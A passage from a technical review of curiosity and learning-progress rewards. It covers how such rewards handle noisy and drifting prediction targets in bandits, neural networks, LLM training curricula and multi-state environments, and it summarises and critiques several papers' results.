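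| Fixation on a jumping target | Squaring and a tiny variance make rare rewards enormous | Compare the largest single reward with the average. Use absolute changes instead |
| Good choices, high error | The predictors are too slow | Replay the same choices with faster or self-adjusting predictors |
| Error that grows late in the run | The choices slide towards one target, possibly because of a statistic with a very long memory | Extend the run and plot each target's share of observations over time |
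| A result that holds with only one bandit | The rewards differ too little, or some pay nothing until a window fills | Log when each action first pays, and compare the reward differences with their noise |

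## Applying the rewards to neural networks

In Linke and colleagues' experiments, each target has its own predictor, with one weight and one step size. A neural network usually predicts many targets with the same weights. An update for one target then changes the predictions for others, equal errors can produce very different weight changes, and each weight's step size applies to several targets. Sharing weights affects every reward, but it affects the reward based on weight change the most.

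### What changes when predictions share weights

A linear network shows the effect most clearly. Each target i has a list of input features, xᵢ, and the network multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. After a prediction error δ on target i, the delta rule changes the weights by αδxᵢ, which moves the prediction for another target j by

αδ(xᵢ · xⱼ)

The product xᵢ · xⱼ measures how much the features of targets i and j overlap. In the four-target task it is zero. When it is positive, observing target i improves the prediction of target j if both estimates are too high or both are too low, and otherwise usually makes it worse.

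Noise therefore does more harm in a network than with separate predictors, where observing a distractor mostly just uses up a time step. Suppose α is 0.25, a distractor with noise variance 1 has an overlap of 0.5 with another target, and the network predicts both means exactly. One more sample of the distractor then adds 0.25² × 0.5² × 1, or about 0.016, to the other target's expected squared error.

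The weight-change reward also loses its common scale. Summed over all weights, the change is α|δ| times the sum of the absolute feature values. If every feature is 0 or 1, an input with 100 active features produces ten times the weight change of an input with 10, for the same error. In deeper networks, the reward also depends on the relative sizes of the weights in different layers, even when the prediction is the same. For example, if an input of 1 is multiplied by two weights in turn, the prediction is the same whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. For the same error, the first pair changes by a total of 2α|δ| and the second by 10.1α|δ|.

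Adam removes most of the remaining information from this reward because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. The total weight change then depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of weights. Adam also averages past gradients, so part of each change comes from observations of other targets.

Weight change reliably favours a drifter over a distractor only if their step sizes differ. A weight that helps predict both targets has only one step size, which Autostep would set from a mixture of their errors. If the targets share all their weights and their features are similar in size, weight change rewards the distractor more than the drifter, as absolute error does.

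A designer can recover part of the original behaviour by giving each target its own output weights and step sizes. Another option is to measure how far the prediction for the observed target moves, instead of how far the weights move. For a single-number predictor, the two measures are the same. The change in the prediction has the target's units, but it still depends on a suitable step size and ignores the effect on other targets.

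### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang wanted a reward that counts those other effects. Ideally, the reward at each step would be how much the latest update lowers the error on everything the system has observed so far. Computing this directly would require running the network on its whole history at every step.

They avoid the cost by adding up the ideal reward over a whole run. For any one observation, the errors in between cancel, and only the error at the time of the observation and the error after the last update remain. They assign the difference to the step at which the system made the observation:

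reward = current error − error on the same observation after training

The cancellation is exact if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The reward measures how much the network still has to learn about an observation, not how fast it is learning, so a slowly learned target can produce as much reward as a quickly learned one.

The final error is unknown during the run, so a second, smaller network called the critic estimates it. Each step has five parts:

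1. The main network, called the world model, predicts the observation, and the system records the error.
2. The world model updates on the observation.
3. The system measures the updated model's error on the same observation and trains the critic to predict that error.
4. The reward is the error from part 1 minus the critic's prediction, with negative values set to zero.
5. The behaviour learner updates on the reward and chooses the next action.

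The experiment uses a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The system moves one cell at a time, starting in the right half next to the border between the halves. The world model predicts the pattern from the cell's row and column, and its error is the straight-line distance between the predicted and actual pixel values. The table shows this error on the left half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. Two rows use random network distillation (RND), which trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and rewards inputs on which the copy is still poor.

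| Reward | Error | Last 5,000 steps spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step error reduction | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic that stores one value per cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Neural critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Raw error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

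A network that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so under raw error the world model learned nothing about the left half. The neural critic's advantage over random moves is clear, since its worst run (1.975) beat the best random run (2.027). Its final error is barely distinguishable from that of the simpler critic, which did better in two of the five runs. The neural critic reduced the error much faster, bringing it below 3.0 after 13,400 steps instead of 25,300, because a visit to one cell also informs its estimates for other cells in the same row or column.

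The visit-count result is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to the time the system keeps spending on noisy cells, but random moves led to more time on those cells and less than half the error. The order of the visits may matter, because every cell uses the same output weights and each noisy pattern disturbs them. Bhaskara and Wang did not test this. Their grid also contains no target that drifts or jumps.

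### Whether one-step reduction averages zero on noise

The one-step reduction in Bhaskara and Wang's table compares the error on the same sample before and after an update, so for a single-number predictor it equals α|δ|, even on pure noise. They argue that one update on pure noise changes the error by zero on average, which is true of the error on fresh samples once a predictor has settled, but not of this reduction.

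The same bias exists in networks. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, call the one-step reduction "prediction gain" and approximate it for small steps of gradient descent. The gain on one sample is α times the squared length of its gradient. Its average splits into two parts:

average prediction gain = true progress + α × variance of the gradient

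(The last term omits the factor α.) True progress is zero on noise that the network has already learned, but the gradient still varies from sample to sample, so the reward stays positive. The reward disappears only if the step size shrinks.

The grid results fit this account, since the system was in the learnable half less often with one-step reduction than with random moves. In an appendix, Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge spurious reward on noisy cells but attribute it to the variability of single updates. Variability may contribute, but a reward that is positive on average is enough on its own to attract the system.

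The critic does not remove the bias either, because it learns from errors measured after the update. For a single-number predictor those errors are (1 − α)|δ|, so once the critic has learned their average, the average reward is α times the average of |δ|, the same as for one-step reduction. The two rewards differ after a target has been neglected. In the earlier example of a drifter ignored for 40 steps, the reward for returning is −1.2 with signed improvement, 0.4 with one-step reduction and about 1.3 with the critic. The critic's reward is larger because it includes all the error that has built up, so it looks promising for drifting targets.

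Setting negative rewards to zero could make the learner favor the distractor over the drifter in the four-target task. With step sizes of 0.01 for the distractor and 0.5 for the drifter, the critic's unclipped reward averages 0.008 for the distractor and 0.146 for the drifter. Clipping removes the negative half of the distractor's fluctuations and raises the averages to 0.245 and 0.169. This problem does not appear in the grid because an error summed over 200 pixels hardly fluctuates. With single-number targets, a designer should leave the reward unclipped.

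### Learning Progress Monitoring

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du avoid the same-sample bias by scoring each observation before the network trains on it. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), updates the world model at intervals. Between updates, the system stores the logarithm of each squared error in a queue of fixed length. At the next update, a second network, the error model, learns from the queue to predict how large the log error was for a given observation and action. The reward is

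error model's prediction − log error of the current world model

and it stays at zero until the queue is full. If the world model has stopped improving on a noisy screen, the two terms are equal on average and so the reward averages zero. The length of the queue matters. If it holds more errors than the system makes between two updates, the error model averages over several older versions of the world model.

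LPM resembles the untested reward that scores the old and the new estimate on the next sample, but it compares errors on different samples. The reward is therefore negative when the system returns to a target that moved while it was looking elsewhere. For the drifter ignored for 40 steps, the squared error grows about 18-fold, so the reward is about −2.9. The logarithm also makes the reward very noisy when the target is a single number. On a Gaussian target that the predictor has learned, the log of one squared error has a standard deviation of 2.2. For an image of 784 pixels with independent errors, the standard deviation would be 0.05. LPM is therefore much better suited to images than to individual sensors.

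Hou, An and Du describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain. They prove only that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a constant c and, under a further condition, is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The reward can therefore still rise while the gain falls. Suppose a learner gives two hypotheses equal odds, and the data are e² times as likely under one of them. By their definitions, the reward is 1/c and the gain is 0.33 nats. If the learner instead starts with 90% on one hypothesis, and the data are e²⁰ times as likely under it, the reward doubles to 2/c but the gain is only 0.11 nats, because the data mostly confirm what the learner already believed.

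The proof also relies on several assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian and has the same variance everywhere. A noisy TV in a quiet room violates this.
- The log-likelihood depends on the parameters only through the log of the mean squared error, although for Gaussian noise with a fixed variance it depends on the mean squared error itself.
- The theorem scores every set of parameters on the same data and averages over the learner's prior beliefs, whereas the algorithm scores one network on new data and averages over past errors.

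A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary, because a comparison with a single older model can be negative even when the gain is positive. The proof needs parameters that fit the data better than the updated model does, but in practice Hou, An and Du assume that the updated model is the best possible fit, which rules out such parameters. Averaging still makes the reward less noisy, which is enough reason to use the error model.

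In a test on handwritten digits, one image always led to itself and another led to a random digit. LPM's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. Another method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps. In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 reachable positions, the learner using LPM visited an average of 1,348 positions across a quiet version and two noisy ones, 7.6% more than with the next-best method. In the quiet version, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better than LPM.

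In a test based on driving a car up a hill, the system could choose an action that replaced its observation with random numbers. Adding this noise source cut LPM's coverage of the possible states from 76.5% to 67.0%. Rewarding disagreement among several networks gave 91.2% without noise and 61.0% with it. LPM was more robust to noise, but its 6-point lead under noise is small beside a standard deviation of 14.6 points over five runs. On Atari games with and without added noise, LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are very rare, the system scored within 20 million steps with LPM, compared with 50 million with RND.

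These experiments measure coverage and game scores, so they give only indirect evidence about the accuracy of many predictions. Rankings of the rewards also depend on what the network learns to represent. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in one framework with three ways of training the world model, and judged each reward by how well the resulting model supported later tasks. No reward was best in every setting. Averaged over nine settings, plain prediction error improved performance by 17.7%, compared with 12.8% and 0.8% for two versions that added their own learned features. RND reached 20.1%, and adding a memory of recent states raised it to 23.8%. None of the environments was designed to contain unlearnable noise, which probably helped the surprise rewards.

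### Predictors that learn in context

Measuring learning progress in a network usually requires a training update for each observation. An in-context learner avoids these updates. It is a sequence model, trained beforehand on many simulated environments, that adapts to a new one by reading the history of observations while its weights stay fixed. The system can measure how much an observation helped by masking it in the history and checking how much worse the model's later predictions become.

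Elmoznino and colleagues proved that such predictions are not, in general, enough to compute information gain. For any reward computed from a fixed, finite number of predictions, there is an environment in which the reward's average differs from the information gain.

For example, suppose one learner believes that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal odds. Another believes that it is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18. Both give the same probability to every sequence of up to three tosses, so any reward based only on those predictions is the same for both. But the first toss brings 0.19 nats of information about the coin under the first belief and 0.25 under the second. Their predictions for longer sequences differ, but the proof constructs a similar pair for any finite number of predictions.

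For the coin, longer sequences solve the problem in the limit. They do not if each state depends on the previous one. Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward that adds up the improvement in all later predictions due to one observation. On average it equals

information gain + help with predicting the next state − information that later observations supply anyway

The last term vanishes as the sequence grows, but the middle one remains. It measures what the observation reveals about the next state beyond what it reveals about the environment's fixed rules. This term is useful for tracking a drifter, although Elmoznino and colleagues treat it as a bias. A learner that already knows how the drifter moves learns nothing about the rules from a noise-free observation, but it still gains 0.35 nats of information about the next position.

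Their reward does recover information gain in Bayesian experimental design, where each outcome depends on the chosen action and a fixed hidden parameter but not on the previous state. The four-target task would be such a setting if it contained only constants and distractors. The reward slowly approaches the information gain from below as the sequence grows. For the 101st sample of a distractor, the reward is half the true gain if 100 more samples follow, and 90% if 900 follow. In this setting the system can also compute the one-step reduction in log error by having the model predict the same experiment again.

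Information gain itself is not always the right standard. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite, undiscounted total information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration. But they also show that when an alarm may ring at any time, the best policy under some information-gain objectives is strictly less informative than another policy.

In-context rewards do not yet suit an online learner. The model needs a stored history of past data, the context window limits the length of that history, and the system computes the rewards only at the end of an episode. A model trained on randomly chosen actions may also predict poorly once a curious system chooses the actions.

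### Choosing a network's next training task

Choosing which task a network trains on next resembles choosing which target to observe, except that training on one task can improve others. Graves and colleagues compared several rewards for this choice. A bandit picked a task, the network trained on one batch from it, and the reward was the measured gain divided by the time the batch took. The bandit picked a task at random in 5% of steps. It also limited rewards to the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles of past rewards, so that one huge reward could not dominate.

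Besides prediction gain, they tested these rewards:

- **Gradient prediction gain** is the squared length of the gradient. Linke and colleagues match it to absolute error, but since it is squared, it corresponds to squared error.
- **Self-prediction gain** is the fall in loss on a second batch from the same task. It has no bias towards noise but varies more.
- **Complexity gain** is the increase in the information stored in the weights. One version measures the KL divergence between a distribution over the weights and a prior, and a cheaper version uses the growth in the weights' squared length.

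In one experiment, the network had to copy a sequence of random bits several times, and the task had 169 combinations of sequence length and number of repeats. With a gradient-based estimate of the KL complexity gain as the reward, the network succeeded on the hardest combination about twice as fast as with uniform sampling. Prediction gain and self-prediction gain were somewhat faster than uniform sampling. Gradient prediction gain and the squared-length versions of complexity gain were much worse, and training only on the hardest combination failed completely. The loss also fell on many combinations that the bandit hardly chose, so the network did not have to train on them all.

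On 20 question-answering tasks, prediction gain, which is biased, clearly beat uniform sampling, while self-prediction gain, which is unbiased, helped less. This is probably weak evidence about noisy targets, because the correct answers in these tasks leave almost no irreducible error, so the bias that comes with prediction gain's lower variance does little harm. Graves and colleagues found uniform sampling surprisingly hard to beat. They suspect that the tasks on which the network improves fastest dominate the shared gradient anyway.

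The bias can change the order of tasks. *A bandit approach to curriculum generation for automatic speech recognition* (2021) ranked the difficulty of speech data by how well it compresses. Self-prediction gain led the system from easy to hard data, whereas prediction gain led it to start with the least compressible data.

### Training problems for language models

Recent work applies the same idea to training language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each right or wrong, and training reinforces answers that score above the group's average. An answer's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

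Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, reward a bandit with the average absolute advantage of the problems in a category. The advantage scales the gradient of each answer, so its size stands in for the size of the update, as |δ| does under the delta rule. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the average absolute advantage is

2√(p(1 − p))

which is largest at p = 0.5. Chen and colleagues compared this reward with random order on two model sizes and nine tests, and it gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The gains were larger on puzzles harder than the training problems. The smaller model's accuracy on the hardest level of a number puzzle rose from 47.9% to 54.2%, for example. The larger model lost 1.1 points on the same test.

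*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports a more careful comparison. The method sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight answers the untrained model gets right. It keeps a Gaussian belief about the spread of scores in each bin and chooses bins by Thompson sampling. For right-or-wrong scores, the spread is proportional to the total size of the advantages. With eight answers, the total is 7.5 if four are right, 4.9 if one is right and 0 if none is.

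This method widens its belief about each bin it doesn't choose, whereas the dynamic Thompson sampling in the 2020 study widens only the belief about the chosen action. That suits restless problems, where an unchosen option can become worthwhile. But the widening is slow. Over a run of 250 steps, it adds a standard deviation of at most 0.05, while the spread itself lies between 0 and 0.5.

Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each method in ten batch layouts, for 168 runs in total. The untrained model had an accuracy of 37.5% on held-out mathematics problems. Uniform sampling raised it to 41.6% at best and the bandit to 42.9%, and the bandit was ahead in seven of the ten layouts. Choosing problems once, before training, gave half to two-thirds of the bandit's extra gain, so the rest comes from adapting the choice as the model changes. DAPO, which generates answers first and then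 discards groups whose answers all score the same, needed about twice as many answers to reach the same accuracy.

Both rewards measure the size of the update rather than progress, so they share the weakness of surprise rewards. If a faulty checker marked a problem right or wrong at random, the problem's score would stay near p = 0.5 and it would keep earning the maximum reward, like a noisy TV. Koyluoglu also notes that a problem the model still fails but is starting to learn has almost no spread, so both rewards would mostly miss it, whereas a learning-progress reward could detect it.

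Other methods do reward progress. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) groups questions by the number of reasoning steps and rewards a bandit for accuracy above a baseline. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the absolute change in performance as its conventional baseline, alongside uniform sampling, and adds an estimate of how much a task helps with later ones. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trains a separate network to pick the problems that most improve the model overall. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) arranges problems in a tree so that the bandit can account for how training on one problem changes the model's performance on related ones. In the linear network, this effect depends on the overlap xᵢ · xⱼ, which a bandit that treats its options as independent ignores.

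## Choosing actions that affect later observations

In the four-target task, every target is always one action away. A robot that must drive to a sensor before reading it has a harder problem, because its position determines what it can observe next, and it may go many steps without learning anything before it gets a useful reading. Its behaviour learner has to find good routes as well as good observations.

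### Predictions in an environment with states

Reinforcement learning researchers describe such an environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a function P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s.

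McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, carried the 2020 problem over to this setting. Their targets are general value functions, which predict how much of some signal the system would collect if it followed a given policy from now on. Each has a policy π, a signal C and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that gives later amounts less weight:

Q(s, a) = E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …]

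The expectation assumes that the system takes action a in state s and then follows π. If a light sensor stands at the end of a corridor, five steps away, and the signal is 1 on arrival and 0 before, then with γ = 0.9 the prediction at the start of the corridor is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The designer can set the discount to zero at the sensor, so that the prediction ends there even though the robot keeps driving. With a single state and a discount of zero everywhere, Q is the expected next sample, as in the four-target task.

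The system follows one policy while learning about many others, so a single step can update several predictors. Each predictor must also account for actions that its own policy would not have taken.

The intrinsic reward for a step is the weight change summed over all predictors. McLeod and colleagues adopted it because of the 2020 results and report no comparison with other rewards. The behaviour learner maximises the discounted sum of future rewards, so a large weight change at a goal also raises the value of the steps leading there. McLeod and colleagues subtract 0.01 from the reward at every step because weight change is never negative, and without the penalty a system with nothing left to learn nearby would have no incentive to leave.

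### Why the rewards and predictions keep changing

As in the four-target task, the reward for a visit shrinks as the predictors improve, but here the behaviour learner has to revise its estimates for the whole route as well as for the last action. The signals may also change, for example when the food at a place slowly runs out.

When a predictor shares weights between states, it fits the states that the system visits most often. When the system takes a new route, the best weights therefore change, even if the environment stays the same. A table with one entry for each state and action barely has this problem.

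In principle, the learner could correct for this by weighting each update by how likely the target policy was to follow the same path. McLeod and colleagues point out that this weight is often zero or near zero, because the target policies are almost deterministic and the system explores. The predictors would then hardly learn. Instead, they let the designer mark the states in which each prediction matters. In an open square with a goal in each corner, each prediction counted only in its own goal's quarter of the square. The system then learned faster and reached a lower error.

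### Learning the routes separately from the signals

Their main remedy splits each prediction into a part that stays fixed and a part that can change. Suppose each state and action has a list of features x(s, a), and the signal is approximately a weighted sum of them, x(s, a) · w. The successor features ψ are the discounted sum of the features that the system would meet under policy π:

ψ(s, a) = E[x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …]

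Multiplying both sides by w gives Q(s, a) ≈ ψ(s, a) · w. The successor features depend only on the environment's layout and the policy, and the weights w depend only on the signal. In the simplest case, described in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026), each state and action has its own feature, and ψ is the expected discounted number of visits to each.

If the signal at the corridor's sensor rises from 1 to 3, a predictor that learns Q directly has to triple five separate estimates. One-step updates carry the change back only one state per trip, so the estimate at the start of the corridor changes on the fifth trip at the earliest. With successor features, the learner corrects all five predictions by changing one weight from 1 to 3.

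McLeod and colleagues prove that once ψ is accurate, the squared error after a change in the signal shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/T, where T is the number of samples. The corresponding bound for learning Q directly shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Ignoring constants, these rates give about 0.0009 and 0.01 at T = 10,000. The proof assumes that the signal changes once and then stays stable. It applies to the average of all estimates made since the change, which would lag behind a drifting signal.

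A weakness of the method is that small errors in the estimated signal add up in the prediction. When γ is 0.9, an error of 0.01 at every step adds up to an error of 0.1. The features must therefore distinguish the goals sharply from the states around them.

The behaviour learner can use the same method, because its reward changes even faster than the signals. Multiplying a target policy's successor features by the estimated reward weights predicts the intrinsic reward the system would collect by following that policy. The system makes this prediction for each action under each target policy, then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the estimates are exact, this rule, called generalised policy improvement, does at least as well in every state as each target policy. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds that the guarantees for new rewards assume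 that one set of features can represent all of those rewards.

### The T-maze

McLeod and colleagues tested the system in a maze with four goals. The system made four predictions, one for the signal at each goal under the policy that takes the shortest route there. Two signals were constants drawn at random between −10 and 10. The third, the distractor, had mean 1 and variance 25. The fourth, the drifter, started at 1 and moved with variance 0.01 per step.

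These numbers make the distractor much more attractive than in the four-target task. If the system returns to the drifter after 20 steps, the drifter's signal has typically moved by about 0.45, whereas a distractor sample typically differs from its mean by 5. At equal step sizes, the distractor therefore produces 11 times the weight change, so the drifter gives more reward only once the distractor's step size falls to less than a tenth of the drifter's.

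They compared successor-feature predictors with Tree-Backup, a method that learns Q directly and passes less credit back along a path when the target policy would have acted differently. Both used a variant of Autostep. In preliminary runs, Adam tracked changing targets much worse, even with all three of its settings tuned.

The system first followed a fixed policy of walking to the nearest goal from random starting points. Over 30 runs, the successor-feature predictors had the lower error, especially late in learning. A least-squares method did much worse, probably because it weights old and new signals equally.

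When the system learned its behaviour from the weight-change reward, it came to visit mainly the drifter's goal if it used successor-feature predictors, but fixated on the distractor's goal if it used Tree-Backup predictors. The fixation was stronger when the system learned its behaviour with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, than when it used generalised policy improvement.

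They did not isolate the cause, but step sizes are a likely one. With successor features, one weight receives every sample of the distractor's signal, so Autostep can quickly lower that weight's step size. Under Tree-Backup, the noise spreads to a separate estimate for every step of the route, and Autostep has to lower the step size of each one separately. Many of these estimates also learn from a neighbouring estimate that is still changing. Logging the step sizes along the route would test this explanation.

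In a continuous version of the maze, where the system observes only its coordinates, generalised policy improvement led to clearly better data than Sarsa, but this depended on features designed by hand. When McLeod and colleagues gave the behaviour learner a standard set of overlapping features, about three times as many as in the hand-designed set, it failed to learn an effective policy.

Replay, which stores past observations and trains on them again, increased the error of the Tree-Backup predictors because old samples of a drifting signal pull the estimate towards outdated values. It helped the successor-feature predictors, which used it only for ψ, the part that does not change. A designer who uses replay therefore needs to know which predictions can go out of date.

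The maze experiments do not show whether the learned behaviour beats taking turns among the goals. McLeod and colleagues measured the fixed turn-taking policy's error mostly in the states it visits, but averaged the learned behaviour's error equally over all states, so the two figures are not comparable.

### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. McLeod and colleagues defined one prediction about reaching the left wall and another about reaching the top of the right-hand hill. A car that acts at random needs thousands of steps to reach the top.

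Over 30 runs, generalised policy improvement brought the car to both places far more often than random actions did, and more often than Sarsa did. It also had the lowest prediction error. The experiment shows that weight change can lead a system to distant places, but it did not test noise or drift, because both signals were always 1 on arrival.

### When planning makes neglect pay

A behaviour learner that plans ahead could respond to these rewards differently from a bandit, because it could anticipate that a neglected drifter will give a larger reward later. Suppose a drifter has no noise and its predictor has a step size of 1. After g steps away, the expected squared weight change is ξ²g, where ξ² is the drift variance. Over many visits, these changes add up to ξ² times the total time, whether the learner returns every 5 steps or every 500. An ideal planner rewarded for squared weight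 change would therefore have no incentive to keep its estimate up to date between visits.

Multiplying the reward by the time since the last visit, g, improves a bandit's choices among drifters, but it would make a planner's choices worse. The planner would gain by staying away, because the reward per step would then grow with g.

The absolute weight change does favour frequent visits, since its average grows only with √g when visits are g steps apart. But maximising it leads to too few visits to distant targets. Suppose two targets drift equally fast, one takes 5 steps to visit and the other takes 20, and the system starts from the same place after each visit. Alternating between them gives an average total squared error of 26ξ². If the system makes k near trips for each far one, the average absolute weight change per step is highest at about k = 27, where the average total squared error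 is 83ξ².

A learner with memory could exploit this fully, but the system in the T-maze probably could not, because its state contains only its position and not the time since each visit.

### Choosing actions by the spread of the return

Another approach computes the behaviour directly from the predictions' uncertainty, without an intrinsic reward. *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations* introduces such a method, GVFExplorer. It estimates M(s, a), the variance of the discounted sum that each prediction concerns, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

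√(Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s)² Mᵢ(s, a))

where i runs over the predictions. The rule comes from minimising the total variance of the estimates. An action matters more if the target policies take it often or if its outcome is unpredictable.

If each action reveals one fixed target, this is the rule of sampling in proportion to σ. It suits drift poorly because the system never stops sampling the distractors. In the four-target task, with a shared step size of 0.25 and the average squared prediction error as M, it would give 35% of the observations to each distractor, none to the constant and 29% to the drifter, which would get 25% under random choice.

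GVFExplorer nevertheless did better in the grid-world experiments. The table shows the mean squared error after two million steps, or four million in the problem with the drifter, over 25 runs.

| Signals to predict | Weight change | Random actions | Target policies in turn | GVFExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distractor under two policies | 2.76 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 0.24 |
| Two distractors | 4.1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
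| One distractor, one drifter | 1.78 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.46 |
| Forty predictions of constants | 53.3 | 2.66 | 2.35 | 1.66 |

The system did worse under weight change than with random actions in every problem, but this is only weak evidence against the reward. The system's step sizes fell on a fixed schedule to a tuned minimum between 0.25 and 0.8, with the same value for the successor features, the signal weights and the behaviour learner. In the 2020 study, weight change also favoured the distractors when step sizes were fixed. Weight change depends on the units too, and the forty constants lay between 50 and 100.

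The target policies in GVFExplorer's first three test problems were close to random. When the policies headed more directly for the goals, following each one in turn reached a similar error to GVFExplorer's with fewer samples. GVFExplorer also needs a second network to estimate the variance, and nobody has tested it on signals with very different ranges.

Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, point out that GVFExplorer chooses actions separately in each state and ignores how often the system can reach that state. It therefore tends to do worse where some rewards are hard to reach by acting at random. Their method plans the visits to all states together, under the constraint that the system enters each state as often as it leaves it.

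The method sends the system to states where the next step makes a large difference to the predicted value. Suppose one state leads to values of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another to 4 or 6. The deviations from the average are then 5 and 1. The bound on the number of samples contains the squared deviation divided by the visit frequency, so the first state should get about 25 times as many visits, as far as the layout allows. The number of samples depends on the hardest combination of policy and reward, not on the sum over all combinations.

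In four small environments, with 30 runs each, this method was accurate throughout, while GVFExplorer and the successor-feature method of McLeod and colleagues had mixed results. But the system is given the reward functions in advance and only the transitions are unknown, so the problem contains no distractors or drifters. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) continues this line of work for a single target policy.

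### What counts as better exploration

These experiments all score a system by its error on predictions that the designer chose. Viteri and colleagues wanted a standard that does not depend on that choice, so they compared policies by the histories of actions and observations each policy produces.

Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone who holds A's history could use it to simulate B's. The simulation may use random numbers, and A may collect data for longer. But the simulated histories must match the probabilities of B's histories, to any desired accuracy, in every possible world, and the simulator doesn't know which world is real. If B's history can't be used to simulate A's under the same conditions, B is strictly worse.

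In the alarm example, a system that inspects the machine at start-up learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. Under the criterion, this loses nothing, because the display's random digits follow a known rule and anyone can generate them. A system that plays with the display instead can't work out whether the alarm will ever ring. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later, so the simulator has to guess, and in one of the possible worlds it will be wrong at least half the time.

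Besides the prediction-error rewards, two other kinds of reward favour the display:

- **Count-based rewards** pay 1/√n for the nth sight of an observation. Over 10,000 steps, a system that inspects collects at most 202, because it sees almost nothing but zeros afterwards. One that keeps pressing the same button collects at least 278.
- **Empowerment** pays for influence over later observations. Only the active display responds to the buttons, so inspecting forfeits this reward.

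Count-based rewards can still work well for finding a hidden prize. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four kinds of intrinsic reward in grid mazes that also had an external reward. Counting visits led to the best exploration when the system observed a simple encoding of the grid, but much worse exploration when it observed images. The study did not measure prediction accuracy.

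Information gain does better on the alarm. It is highest when the system inspects, for any discount below 1 or any fixed number of steps. Inspecting loses this advantage only when the designer sums the undiscounted gain over an endless run, because every policy then gains exactly 2 bits, including those that never inspect.

The reason is that silence also carries information. Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of ½ that the alarm never rings, and make each later ringing time half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, the probability that it will still ring is 1/1025. On average the remaining uncertainty goes to zero, but if the alarm is going to ring at the eleventh check, the system is almost certain after the tenth that it never will.

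### When information-based rewards work

Under Viteri and colleagues' guarantee, undiscounted total information gain rewards every strictly better policy. The guarantee covers any finite number of possible worlds, provided the learner starts by giving each world a nonzero probability, and it also holds for the Brier reward. The finite number matters because a small average error then limits the error in every world. If there are 16 equally likely worlds and the average simulation error is 0.01, the error in any one world is at most 0.16.

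Some infinite sets of worlds also work if the learner's initial uncertainty is finite and the set contains the limit of every sequence of worlds that grow more and more alike. The alarm example fails the second condition because worlds with later and later alarms approach a world where inspection gives the answer "yes" but the alarm never rings, and the set does not include that world.

The guarantee applies to undiscounted totals, but behaviour learners usually discount future rewards. Suppose a system must choose permanently between learning one bit now and learning both that bit and a second one in ten steps' time. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the second option is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70 bits, so the system chooses the first option and never learns the second bit.

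Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always prefers the better policy. It penalises the error in simulating each experiment on a list of those a system could have run. No general algorithm can compute it, although restricted versions may be practical. In their 22 families of small environments, minimising the average simulation error over three steps gave better four-step results than the Brier reward in 18 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. The evidence for the new score is weak because they designed the controls after seeing these cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over the Brier reward.

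These results concern ideal maximisers. A real learner may fail to find the best policy, or may learn useful things on the way to a bad one. Tracking also counts for nothing under this criterion. If the system knows how a drifter moves, a simulator can generate drifter readings with the right probabilities without observing the drifter, just as it can generate the display's digits. A system that ignores the drifter therefore counts as exploring as well as one that tracks it, however wrong its estimate becomes.

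### What carries over from the one-state task

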